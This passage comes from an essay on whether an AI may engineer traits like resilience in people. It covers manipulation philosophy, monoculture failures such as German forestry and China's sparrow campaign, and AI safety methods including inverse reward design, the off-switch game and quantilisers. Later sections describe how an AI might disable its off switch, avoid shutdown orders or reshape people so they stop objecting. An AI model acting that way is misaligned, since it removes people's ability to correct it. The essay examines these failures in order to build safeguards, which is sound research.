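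Compatibilists answer in two ways. *Hard-line* compatibilists accept that the manipulated person is responsible. McKenna argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4. Since Pereboom himself claims that there is no relevant difference between the cases, McKenna concludes that the same is true of Case 1. *Soft-line* compatibilists say that manipulation removes something ordinary people have. John Martin Fischer holds Plum responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation stops the result from being the person's own intentional action at all.

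The manipulator's involvement may not explain the intuition. In another of Mele's cases, psychologists erase the values of a gentle woman called Sally while she sleeps and give her those of a killer named Chuck. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, sees no reason not to, and does it. Many people think she isn't to blame. But De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, who goes through a similar change because of a freak electromagnetic storm. If Natalie isn't to blame either, manipulation by another person can't be what excuses Sally.

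A reversed version of the case is closer to what an AI would be trying to do. The psychologists give Chuck kind values, and he does charitable things he would never have considered before. Many people judge that he deserves no credit, though some philosophers would praise him. The people he helps are just as well off whether or not he deserves credit. These arguments are about credit and blame, so they show that Ines's resilience lacks value only if the creator wanted people to deserve credit for it.

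### Present wants and past causes

Harry Frankfurt went furthest in denying that a person's history affects whether she acts freely. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, explains Frankfurt's account through two levels of desire. A person may want coffee, and may also want that desire to be the one that moves her. On this account, she acts freely when the desires at both levels fit together in the right way. This is a *structural* view, because only the arrangement of her desires at the time matters. Frankfurt applied it even to someone whose whole character comes from a manipulator. In a passage McKenna quotes, he says "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". On this view, if Ines wholeheartedly endorses the way she now copes, her resilience is her own.

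The community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. They are content, nobody coerces them, and they want the desires they have. Robert Kane argues that they would be perfectly free if freedom required nothing more, but that they lack freedom in a deeper sense because somebody else created their purposes.

In Mele's case of Ann and Beth, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful thought, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants more philosophers like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives her, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove the ones that compete with them. Beth now works like Ann and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. The dean has maximised a trait in Beth, and asking her how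 satisfied she is would not reveal anything wrong.

On a *historical* view, Beth's past matters. McKenna distinguishes positive versions, which require a particular kind of past, from negative ones, which only exclude a bad kind. Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold a positive view. Roughly, a person must have come, on good evidence, to see herself as an agent and a fair target for praise and blame. Mele recommends a negative view to compatibilists, although he takes no side on whether compatibilism is true. On that view, Beth doesn't act freely if she acts from values that she can't shed and that she acquired through a process that bypassed her ability to assess them.

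John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) bases the autonomy of a desire on the person's attitude to how it developed. A desire is autonomous if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to how it was happening. Her reflection must also be reasonably rational and free of influences that disable it. To apply this to Ines, you would tell her about the treatment and ask whether she would have resisted it at the time. The condition on reflection matters because a competent AI would have made sure that she approved.

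On a negative view such as Mele's, it is wrong for an AI to treat adults secretly, but there is nothing wrong with the character of someone bred for resilience. Ines and Beth already had developed minds that somebody could bypass, but Ernie didn't yet exist when Diana acted. De Marco and Cyr point out that views of this kind therefore can't distinguish Ernie from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. The view may well be correct about the bred person, who didn't choose her genes any more than anyone else did. The case against breeding then has to rest on something else, such as what the AI does to the people it forbids to have children.

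### The freedom to fall

Bioethicists have argued about whether it is right to produce virtue deliberately. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think humanity's technology has advanced faster than its moral instincts, and they defend research into drugs or other treatments that would make people more altruistic and fair. John Harris's reply, *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), takes its main idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what you must, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would remove virtue as well as vice. He prefers education and better reasoning, which leave people free to choose.

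Savulescu and Persson argued in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012) that people who are already unusually kind aren't less free than others, so someone made equally kind by a treatment needn't be less free either. They also imagined a computer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's thoughts. When somebody intends to commit a murder or another very serious wrong, the machine changes that intention, and the person believes they simply thought better of it. It ignores lesser wrongs. Savulescu and Persson accept that this takes away the freedom to do terrible things, but they think the loss could be worth it. The machine does nothing to people who never intend such wrongs, so it is hard to see how it could make their good behaviour less valuable.

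A similar machine for grief might step in only when a bereaved person is about to give up. If it affected 5% of people, then on a structural view the other 95% would cope exactly as they would have without it, and their resilience would be genuine. Harris could say that even they are no longer free to fall. With a choice target, most of the value would remain if the creator knew which lives the machine had changed. Otherwise, everyone would appear to have coped, and the result would provide very little evidence.

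Harris's argument is strongest against a machine that guarantees the result. It is weak against a treatment that only makes good behaviour easier, since good parents and good sleep do that too. The argument also fits some traits better than others. Honesty plausibly requires the possibility of lying, but it is less clear that resilience requires a real risk of giving up for good.

### Wants that shrink to fit

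A person's wants can change to suit bad circumstances without anyone planning it. The fox in Aesop's fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called the result an *adaptive preference*. The fox is no longer frustrated, so he is doing well if we judge only by whether his wants are satisfied. Elster distinguished this kind of change, which happens without the fox's awareness, from deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic might.

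Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they weren't angry about their conditions and didn't think of them as unhealthy, since they knew nothing else. Their acceptance was real, but Nussbaum argues that it is poor evidence that their lives were going well.

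Resilience is unusually prone to this problem because much of it consists of coping with what you can't change. An AI couldn't tell from a recovery score whether a woman has come through her loss or has stopped expecting anything. It could even raise the score by making life worse in ways people would get used to.

But giving up an impossible wish isn't always a loss. Nussbaum notes that a child who longs to fly like a bird is sensible to drop the idea. So she asks what people are actually able to do and be, rather than where their preferences came from. She lists the capabilities she thinks everybody should have, including health, bodily safety and control over their surroundings. This is a present-day standard, although it measures more than mood. An AI could apply a rough version by restoring the missing option and seeing whether people take it. If the women choose clean water once they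 can get it, their earlier contentment was a bad guide to what they valued. But an AI maximising contentment would have a reason not to run the test.

### The case for ignoring origins

Cyr gives the strongest argument that origins don't matter. Everybody begins life with a psychological make-up they didn't choose. If you can't act freely from a character you didn't control, then your earliest choices weren't free, so you didn't control the character they formed, or any character you developed from it. So either nobody is free, or people can be free despite having a character they didn't control.

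He illustrates this with Greg Egan's story *Reasons to Be Cheerful*. Brain damage has left the narrator, Mark, unable to enjoy anything. Doctors give him an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men, with controls for adjusting what he likes. Mark uses the controls to fall in love with a woman called Julia and worries that he didn't really choose her. Later he looks at his father and reflects that everyone's feelings come from ancestors and chance, and that 4,000 more contributors hardly change that.

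Some ordinary cases suggest that a produced trait can have the same value as one people develop themselves. McKenna points to new parents and religious converts, who may change radically without having foreseen or controlled it. People don't usually think that a mother's love for her baby is less her own because hormones helped produce it, or that a child's immunity to measles is worth less because it came from a vaccine.

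This argument seems to succeed against the claim that people must be the ultimate source of their own traits, since no one could meet that standard, but it doesn't show that all histories are equally good. A supporter of Mele's view can accept that nobody chooses their starting character and still object when somebody overrides the judgement a person has since developed. Even McKenna, who defends the structural view, accepts that some history matters. A driver who chose to drink and drive is responsible for a crash, while an equally drunk driver whom somebody force-fed tequila isn't.

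The vaccine comparison also works only for a capacity. Someone who takes a taxi to the end of a marathon arrives at the same place as the runners, but hasn't run it. Ines is as good as Ruth if the creator wanted people who can cope with loss, but not if it wanted people to have come through loss. The two women also differ in practice, because Ruth knows what she survived and who helped her. To match her completely, Ines would need memories of ten years that never happened, and her confidence would then be based on a lie.

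| Whose view | Ines, treated overnight without being asked | A woman bred to be resilient |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Her resilience is her own if she is wholeheartedly behind it | The same |
| Mele | Not her own if she can't shed it | Her own |
| Christman | Her own unless she would have resisted the treatment | Her own unless she would reject how it developed |
| Pereboom | She deserves no credit, but nor does Ruth if determinism is true | The same |
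| Hick | Worth less than Ruth's | Worth less, unless she still had to struggle for it |
| Harris | No virtue in it if she can't fail | The same |
| Nussbaum | Good only if she also has real choices in life | The same |

None of these views implies that the AI may act, because the value of a result does not establish a right to produce it. Even if Frankfurt is right that Beth's new values are fully her own, the dean did something terrible to the woman she was before.

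Asking Ines first would change more of the table than any improvement in the treatment. If she understood the treatment and freely chose it, nobody would have bypassed her judgement, and her later resilience would trace back to her own decision. McKenna calls this kind of freedom *derivative* and gives the example of Ulysses, who freely listened to the sirens because he had chosen to be tied to the mast. Hick might still prefer Ruth's ten years, but Mele and Christman would have much less to object to. The AI would have to accept a refusal, though, and avoid influencing her answer, which it would have a reason to influence if it were trying to maximise the number of resilient people.

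## What changes when the whole of humanity is optimised at once

Anyone who doubted the treatment that made Ines resilient could compare her with Ruth, who became resilient without it. If an AI treated all eight billion people, no untreated person would be left for comparison. A wrong guess about the creator's wishes would harm more people and be harder to discover and undo. This is true whether the creator is a company, humanity or a simulator. For a simulator, uniform lives would also make poor training data.

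### Four effects of scale

Suppose an AI runs a grief programme in half the towns of a country. Average recovery falls from 60 days to 45 in those towns, and from 60 to 50 in the others, perhaps because the economy picked up. The programme therefore shortened recovery by 5 days. If every town had the programme, the AI would see a 15-day improvement but couldn't tell how much of it the programme had caused. Harm would be just as hard to measure. If a fifth fewer people married over the same period, nobody could tell whether this was because the programme had weakened people's attachments or because housing had become more expensive. Adding more people to the programme doesn't help, because the comparison requires people outside it.

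Friends and relatives would be the most likely to notice a mistake, since they would find it strange if a man went back to work the day after his wife died. Suppose 10% of them would complain if the programme was harming people, and 1% would complain even if it wasn't. A low rate of complaints would then be good evidence that the programme was safe. But the programme also teaches everyone that quick recovery is normal. If only 0.1% would now complain in either case, the lack of complaints is no evidence of safety, although the AI could easily mistake it for approval. The American sterilisation laws ruined tens of thousands of lives, but nearly everybody else could still recognise the error.

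Parents, teachers and priests often give bad advice about grief, but they don't all give the same bad advice. Suppose *n* advisers make errors with a standard deviation of *σ*, and any two of their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The standard deviation of their average error is

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If 10,000 schools each teach children how long to grieve, and each is typically wrong by 10 days, the average lesson is wrong by only about 0.1 days when the errors are independent. A correlation of 0.1 between the schools' errors raises this to 3.2 days. If one AI writes the lesson for every school, the average is wrong by the full 10 days. Each school is still as wrong as before, but society no longer has a mix of people who grieve too briefly and people who grieve too long.

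Shared errors also make the worst case much more likely. Suppose 100 regions each have a 10% chance of adopting a ruinous programme. On average, 10 of them will do so, whether they choose independently or one AI makes a single choice for all of them. But the chance that all 100 go wrong is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ if they choose independently and 1 in 10 if the AI chooses, and then no healthy region is left to help.

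Some damage may appear only after the means of repairing it have gone. As people recover from grief faster, employers might drop compassionate leave, and families might stop sitting with mourners. If an epidemic then killed somebody in every household, people might badly need this support and no longer know how to provide it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this general pattern, in which small disruptions weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. If the AI starts with newborn children and the harm becomes clear when they reach 60, everybody who grew up without the programme will be over 60. Even if the AI stopped the programme in a day, raising people differently would take another generation.

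### German scientific forestry

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony were short of wood and wanted to know how much their forests would yield. *Seeing Like a State* (James C. Scott, 2020 edition) describes an early survey in which assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and marked every tree with the matching nail. They counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Foresters could then estimate the wood in the whole forest and the revenue it would bring.

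Early foresters recorded saleable wood in their tables. They left out the grazing, fodder and medicines that peasants took from the forest, as well as the undergrowth, dead wood, insects and fungi that helped keep the soil fertile. Later foresters made the forest itself more like the tables by clearing the undergrowth and planting conifers of a single age in straight rows, often only Norway spruce. They also came to judge a forest by how tidy it looked, so they would have seen missing undergrowth as a good sign.

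Scott gives no figure for the first gains but says the profits were stunning. One crop could take eighty years to mature. A forester he quotes says the damage took about a century to show clearly, and that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20% to 30%. Scott's explanation is that the first crop drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up.

Forestry research supports only part of this account. *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, Evans's 1997 review of the evidence, found few proven cases of widespread decline. Spruce grew badly in Saxony in the 1920s, but much of the trouble came from planting it on unsuitable sites. In South Australia, the second crop of pine grew about 30% less than the first. Experiments traced this largely to weeds and to harvesting that stripped organic matter from the soil, and better practice eliminated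 the decline. Across most of a large pine plantation in Swaziland, the third crop produced 302 cubic metres of wood per hectare, compared with 284 for the second. Chinese fir did much worse. Reports suggest its yield fell by about 10% after the first crop and by up to 40% more after the second, a combined loss of up to about 46%.

Growing a single species doesn't always ruin the soil, and Scott probably blames uniformity too much. The mistake in Saxony was partly planting the same tree on suitable and unsuitable land alike, much as an AI might raise everybody to recover quickly, whatever their lives are like. Evans's reassuring figures also cover only wood, so they don't measure what the peasants lost.

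A single species can still expose a whole country to one risk. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that Germany's spruce stock fell by 17% between 2012 and 2022, which it attributes to climate change, while the country's pine stock grew.

The foresters discovered the problem because the quantity they cared about eventually fell. An AI might never get that warning, because its recovery scores could keep improving. The Australians could also find the cause by trying different methods on different plots, which is impossible once every plot gets the same treatment.

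### China's sparrow campaign

In 1955, Mao Zedong heard from farmers that sparrows were eating their grain. He put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. From 1958, volunteers all over China destroyed nests and banged pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. The volunteers killed an estimated two billion sparrows in two years.

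Newspapers reported how many sparrows each province had killed. The officials had considered the grain that sparrows eat but not the insects, which can make up 70% to 80% of a young sparrow's diet in spring and summer. Biologists had pointed this out, and one of them, Zhu Xi, warned that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import sparrows from abroad.

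Frank, Wang and colleagues estimated the damage in *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025). The campaign had covered the whole country, so they had no untreated counties to compare, and nobody had counted the sparrows beforehand. They used modern sightings and environmental data to estimate how suitable each county was for sparrows, because the campaign should have made the most difference where sparrows had been most common. In records from 610 rural counties, suitability didn't predict harvests before the campaign. Afterwards, each additional standard deviation of suitability was associated with a further drop of 5.3% in rice yields and 8.7% in wheat yields.

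From these results, they calculate that killing the sparrows caused 19.6% of the national fall in crop yields during the famine of 1959 to 1961, and nearly two million deaths. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million, so the sparrow campaign would account for roughly 4% to 12% of it. The government made matters worse by demanding more grain from the counties that had lost the most sparrows, apparently because it expected their harvests to grow.

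Sweet potatoes grow underground and are less vulnerable to these insects. They did better in the same counties, which fits the explanation, but there are no county records of insect outbreaks to confirm it. The Great Leap Forward was disrupting farming at the same time, although the results hold when the economists allow for several of its other effects. The national totals are less certain than the differences between counties, because they depend on estimating what would have happened if nobody had killed sparrows.

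The error became clear in 1959, when insects spread through the countryside and stripped city trees of their leaves. The Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though the evidence is anecdotal. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, rice and wheat yields had recovered by 1965.

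The campaign against sparrows did not impair its critics' judgement, and other countries still had sparrows. If an AI conditioned everyone on Earth, there might be no competent critics left and no unaffected population to learn from.

### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI, and the ants stand for us. In the first version, the humans serve only purposes that ants can conceive, so they build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters but never study disease, because ants have no concept of it. When ants start dying in large numbers and their colonies collapse, the humans calmly carry on with their usual tasks.

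In a later version, the humans do study disease and identify a fungus that is killing the ants. But they are only allowed to act in ways that ants can recognise. They can steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, so many colonies still collapse.

Giving the humans more freedom creates a different problem. In another version, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies to kill them. Some ants get eaten, and no ant could understand what an anteater farm is, even if somebody tried to explain.

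This is a thought experiment, and Conitzer allows that people may mean a less extreme form of AI when they talk about alignment. People can also ask an AI to investigate things they don't understand, which ants can't do. But the first version shows another risk of giving everyone the same narrow goal. If a few humans had been free to follow their curiosity, one might have learned about fungi before the colonies needed help.

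### Similar texts and similar people

Hundreds of millions of people already consult a small number of AI models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how varied the models' answers are. It gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, and each model answered every request 50 times. It measured the similarity of the answers on a scale where unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a self-help page.

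Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will share a subject and vocabulary even if their ideas differ. They therefore used two methods to identify pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and examined those pairs.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
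|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as measured by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to an AI's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to a clustering method | 61% | 32% |

The first row comes from a test with a setting meant to increase variety. The models' answers are still more alike than their shared subject would explain, but much of the similarity arises because the models are answering the same request.

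It also isn't clear that people would be more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but people have used that comparison since ancient Greece. The researchers collected human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use them as a comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of them. This is a small example of how hard it is already becoming to find a comparison group that language models haven't influenced.

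These results are about what models write, and experiments on people's own work are less consistent. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories. Readers rated the stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from an AI, but those stories were also more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people earlier ideas, asked them to suggest their own, and showed those suggestions to later participants. But in this experiment, the groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection than the groups that saw none.

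Both experiments measured work done with AI ideas at hand or just after seeing them, so neither shows that the people themselves had changed. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this, because its 1,100 participants finished with a round in which nobody had help. AI assistance improved people's work while they had it, but there were signs that it made them less creative afterwards. This is some evidence of an effect on people, but only on their creativity within a short experiment. It is unknown whether years of using the same models make people think or grieve alike.

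### Markets, states and rival AIs

You could reply that no single AI will ever control everyone. Companies compete for customers, and governments distrust one another's technology. Rival AIs might make different guesses about what the creator wants. If one AI taught its users to shrug off every loss, other people would see the results and choose a different AI.

Rival AIs would help, but how much depends on how different their mistakes are. If three AIs each advise a third of humanity and their errors are independent, the formula for shared errors gives a typical average error 42% smaller than with one AI. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is only 7% smaller. AIs trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes, although Jiang and colleagues measured similarity in wording, which doesn't prove this.

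Markets can also reduce variety even when everybody chooses freely. Suppose people given the resilience treatment take 15 days off after a bereavement instead of 60, and employers prefer to hire them. Parents who would rather not have their children treated then have to consider the children's job prospects. If a tenth of the families still refusing the treatment give in each year, about 12% are left after 20 years and 0.5% after 50. Some employers might prefer people who grieve slowly, perhaps for work in hospices, but they would need to offer enough jobs to offset the pressure from other employers.

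States can protect exceptions, but small exceptions may not last. Frank and colleagues recount that some of Beijing's sparrows took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy, which refused to let the Chinese in to scare the birds away. People surrounded the embassy and drummed for two days, and the Poles then had to clear away the dead sparrows with shovels.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) give a broader reason not to rely on competition. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and co-operation. If AI systems gradually take over those roles, companies and states will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI ever seizes power. People could also lose the money and influence they would need to reverse the change. The result might be *lock-in*, a situation that nobody can get out of, even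 if many people want to.

The argument doesn't imply that people will become alike, since many different AIs could take over people's roles in many ways. But it weakens the claim that competition would preserve the variety people care about. Rival AIs would compete to satisfy whoever had money or power, and that might be employers who want quick recovery. An AI that optimises people for a trait would still need people, but only for that trait.

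Gradual disempowerment is still a prediction, and it depends on AI being able to replace people in most important roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people would have more time to notice the problem while they still had the power to act. Rivalry would protect people best if it left some large populations that no AI was trying to improve and that had enough wealth and political power to keep refusing.

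## How an AI can be kept from maximising an objective it may have wrong

Large populations that can refuse an AI's improvements are a safeguard outside the AI. Developers can also change how the AI makes decisions, so that a wrong guess about its objective does less damage. Most methods for doing this assume that the creator is a developer or a user, who can at least state a goal or answer a question. Several of them stop working if the creator is a simulator.

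### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A developer who tells an AI to shorten recovery times has probably pictured it offering sick pay and counselling. She hasn't thought about breeding, so her instruction is very poor evidence about whether she would want it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a method on this observation. The AI treats the stated goal as a clue to the true one, and reads it in the light of the situations the developer had in mind. In their model,

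Pr(stated goal | true goal) ∝ e^(*βV*),

where *V* is the true value of the behaviour that the stated goal would produce in those situations, and *β* is larger for developers who are better at choosing goals. The AI then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the stated goal to the likely true ones.

Suppose the developer considered only sick pay and counselling, neither of which weakens anyone's attachments. She would have been equally happy with the results whether she cared only about speed or also about attachment. Her instruction is therefore no evidence of which goal she has, and the AI should remain as unsure as before.

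Uncertainty about its objective isn't enough to make an AI safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI that maximises the average over its candidate goals behaves exactly like an AI with one averaged goal and no doubts. This is why, in the earlier example, a big enough imagined gain from breeding could outweigh a 94% chance that breeding was worthless. They have the AI choose the plan with the best worst case instead. Breeding was worth 100 if only speed mattered and 0 if people should find their own way, while ordinary help was worth 70 in the first case and 60 in the second. The worst case is therefore 0 for breeding and 60 for help, so the AI offers help, and it would still do so if the 100 became a million.

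This rule's choice can change when a constant is added to one goal's scores. Adding 1,000 to every score under "people should find their own way" doesn't change what that goal recommends, but breeding is then worth at least 100 and help at least 70, so the AI starts breeding people. To prevent this, the scores need a common reference point. In the researchers' tests, the best reference point was the robot's average behaviour in training. If ordinary help is the reference point here and scores 0 under both goals, breeding scores +30 under one goal and −60 under the other, and the AI goes back to offering help.

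"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a small grid world containing lava, which the robot's designer had not planned for. A robot that took its stated goal literally often drove into the lava, while one that used the method mostly went round it. Both did worse when they relied on software that classified all terrain as grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. An AI whose records list everybody as "recovered" or "not recovered" would have similar trouble, since a man who never cared about his wife would count as recovered.

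The method would probably stop the breeding programme, but it would also stop some good things. The robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava, and a cautious AI might withhold a new treatment for severe depression. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the AI will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, and they warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the AI's candidate goals include something close to the true one. If the creator cares about something that none of the candidates cover, the worst case won't include losing it. A simulator is a harder case because it has stated no goal for the AI to interpret, and for any plan the AI can imagine a simulator that would hate it.

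### Why an unsure AI might let people stop it

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth *U* to the person. The person knows whether *U* is positive, but the AI has only a probability distribution over *U*.

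Suppose the AI wants to start a grief programme that is worth either +10 or −10 to the people in it, and it is 70% sure of the good outcome. Starting it at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the AI instead lets a person decide, and that person judges correctly, they will allow the programme when it is good and stop it when it is bad, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Deferring is worth 3 more, even though the AI wants only what is best for people and thinks the programme is a good idea.

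| How sure the AI is that the programme is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Wrong decisions it will tolerate from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | Up to 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | Up to 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | Up to 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

The last column allows for people who make mistakes. With these payoffs, the AI defers only to somebody who is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a very confident AI won't defer to any adult either.

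An AI that has learned all it can about its creator no longer has a reason to ask, which is a problem if what it learned is wrong. Developers could keep it permanently unsure, but the same paper shows that an AI with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more options to choose from. Whether the AI defers also depends on how bad it considers a mistake. If a bad programme were worth −500 instead of −10, an AI that was 99% sure its programme was good would still defer to a person who was wrong a third of the time. That is an argument for making AIs treat irreversible changes to people as very bad, though somebody would then have to decide correctly how bad.

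Later work has made the conditions more exact. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person isn't fully rational, an AI will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain. The proof doesn't show that uncertainty is enough to prevent this. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together guarantee that an AI of this type obeys a request to shut down. Among them, people must never ask for a shutdown that isn't needed, and the AI must know what they have observed, which can include things no AI was present for, such as a widow's forty years of marriage.

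The people in the resilience example would get some protection early on, while the AI was unsure and they could still judge the programme. But the game assumes that what people want doesn't change. An AI that has spent ten years teaching everyone to value quick recovery can ask their permission and get it. The game also assumes that the AI can learn what people want only from whether they switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI with other ways to learn might disable the switch, study people and then decide for itself.

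If the AI serves a simulator, the incentive to wait for a person's decision may disappear completely. Waiting is better than acting only because that decision carries information about *U*. If *U* is the programme's value to a simulator, and people know no more about simulators than the AI does, their decision is as uninformative as a coin toss. If it lets the programme go ahead half the time, waiting is worth 2 and acting is worth 4. An AI that believed Simulation Theology would therefore need a rule, such as Habdank's authority limit, to make it defer to humans, because its own uncertainty wouldn't give it a reason to.

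### When the doubt is in the wrong place

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the incentive to defer depends on whether the AI's model of people is right. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In it, an AI tries to satisfy a person's wishes while learning what they are. Carey's examples are small games with invented payoffs, and one of them fits the grief programme.

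Suppose the programme is worth 2 if people can manage with weaker attachments and −50 if they can't, and the AI correctly thinks these are equally likely. Ordinary help is worth 1 either way. A properly built AI will listen to people, because their advice can change its choice. But one time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI reads the −50 as +54. It is still correctly unsure whether people can manage, but the programme now looks better than ordinary help in both cases, so nothing anyone says about attachment could change its choice.

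The disaster happens in 5% of cases, when the faulty AI meets people who can't manage. It contributes −2.5 to the average result, and the other cases can't make up for that because the best outcome is worth only 2. An off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI expects at least 2 from carrying on, whatever people can manage, and 0 from stopping.

Carey then hard-codes the AI to stop when told to. People can now ask for ordinary help and shut the AI down if it starts the programme anyway, which gives an average of 0.9. This works until the AI finds a way to avoid situations in which they could give the order. Giving it a large reward for being shut down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received is fragile, because any tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts,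 is enough to make the AI avoid it. In the resilience example, if people can order a shutdown only after enough complaints, the AI could avoid the order by making people less inclined to complain.

A wrong prior has much the same effect as a sign error. An AI that assigns zero probability to "grief is valuable" can't learn it from any number of grieving people. It will find some other explanation for what they say, perhaps that they are too upset to know what they want.

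Carey shows how a safeguard could fail if it has an AI test its model by predicting what people will do, and lets it act alone only if its predictions are good. Suppose the AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as "action A". It sees people choose A every time and concludes that it understands them perfectly, but when it acts, it always performs the bad version. An AI that recorded "went back to work because she felt better" and "went back to work because she was afraid" as the same event would pass the test and then start frightening people into going back to work.

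He concludes that the off switch should depend on as little as possible. He wants a small module that engineers can verify separately, that can override everything else, and that the AI has no incentive to damage and a slight incentive to keep. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one. The requirement seems right, because people need the switch most when the rest of the AI is wrong.

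### Picking from ordinary behaviour

Another approach keeps the objective but limits how hard the AI pursues it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announces Jessica Taylor's proposal for a *quantiliser*. Taylor's abstract gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. An ordinary maximiser picks the action with the highest score, whereas a quantiliser ranks the things people ordinarily do by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

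Suppose *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in ordinary behaviour. Throwing away the bottom 99% of behaviour makes everything that remains 100 times more likely, so in general the quantiliser's probability of choosing *a* satisfies

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

If *h*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and harm can't be negative, then multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

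expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour.

With *q* = 0.01, the AI may do up to 100 times as much harm on average as the people it copies. If one ordinary bereavement programme in a million ended in catastrophe, the AI's programme would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. This holds even if the AI doesn't know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares the AI's choice to taking an apple from a large heap that contains a rotten one. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, but a hard search for the one with the highest score might find the rotten one.

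The bound protects well against bizarre plans. No welfare office has bred its clients for resilience, so if the list contains only what welfare offices do, the AI has no chance of choosing that plan. The bound protects much less against things people already do to one another. Suppose 2% of ordinary programmes work by shaming people who grieve for long. A hundred times 2% is more than 100%, so under the bound every programme in the top 1% could use shame. They might well, because shame gets people back to work quickly and programmes that use it would therefore rank near the top. American officials sterilised tens of thousands of people as a matter of ordinary policy, so a list drawn from their records would have made forced sterilisation one of the AI's options.

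The bound can also be loose when harm requires several steps. If the AI quantilises each choice separately, a particular sequence of three choices may become up to a million (100 × 100 × 100) times more likely. Ranking whole plans avoids this but requires a trustworthy list of them, and nobody has experience of running one programme for eight billion people on which to base that list.

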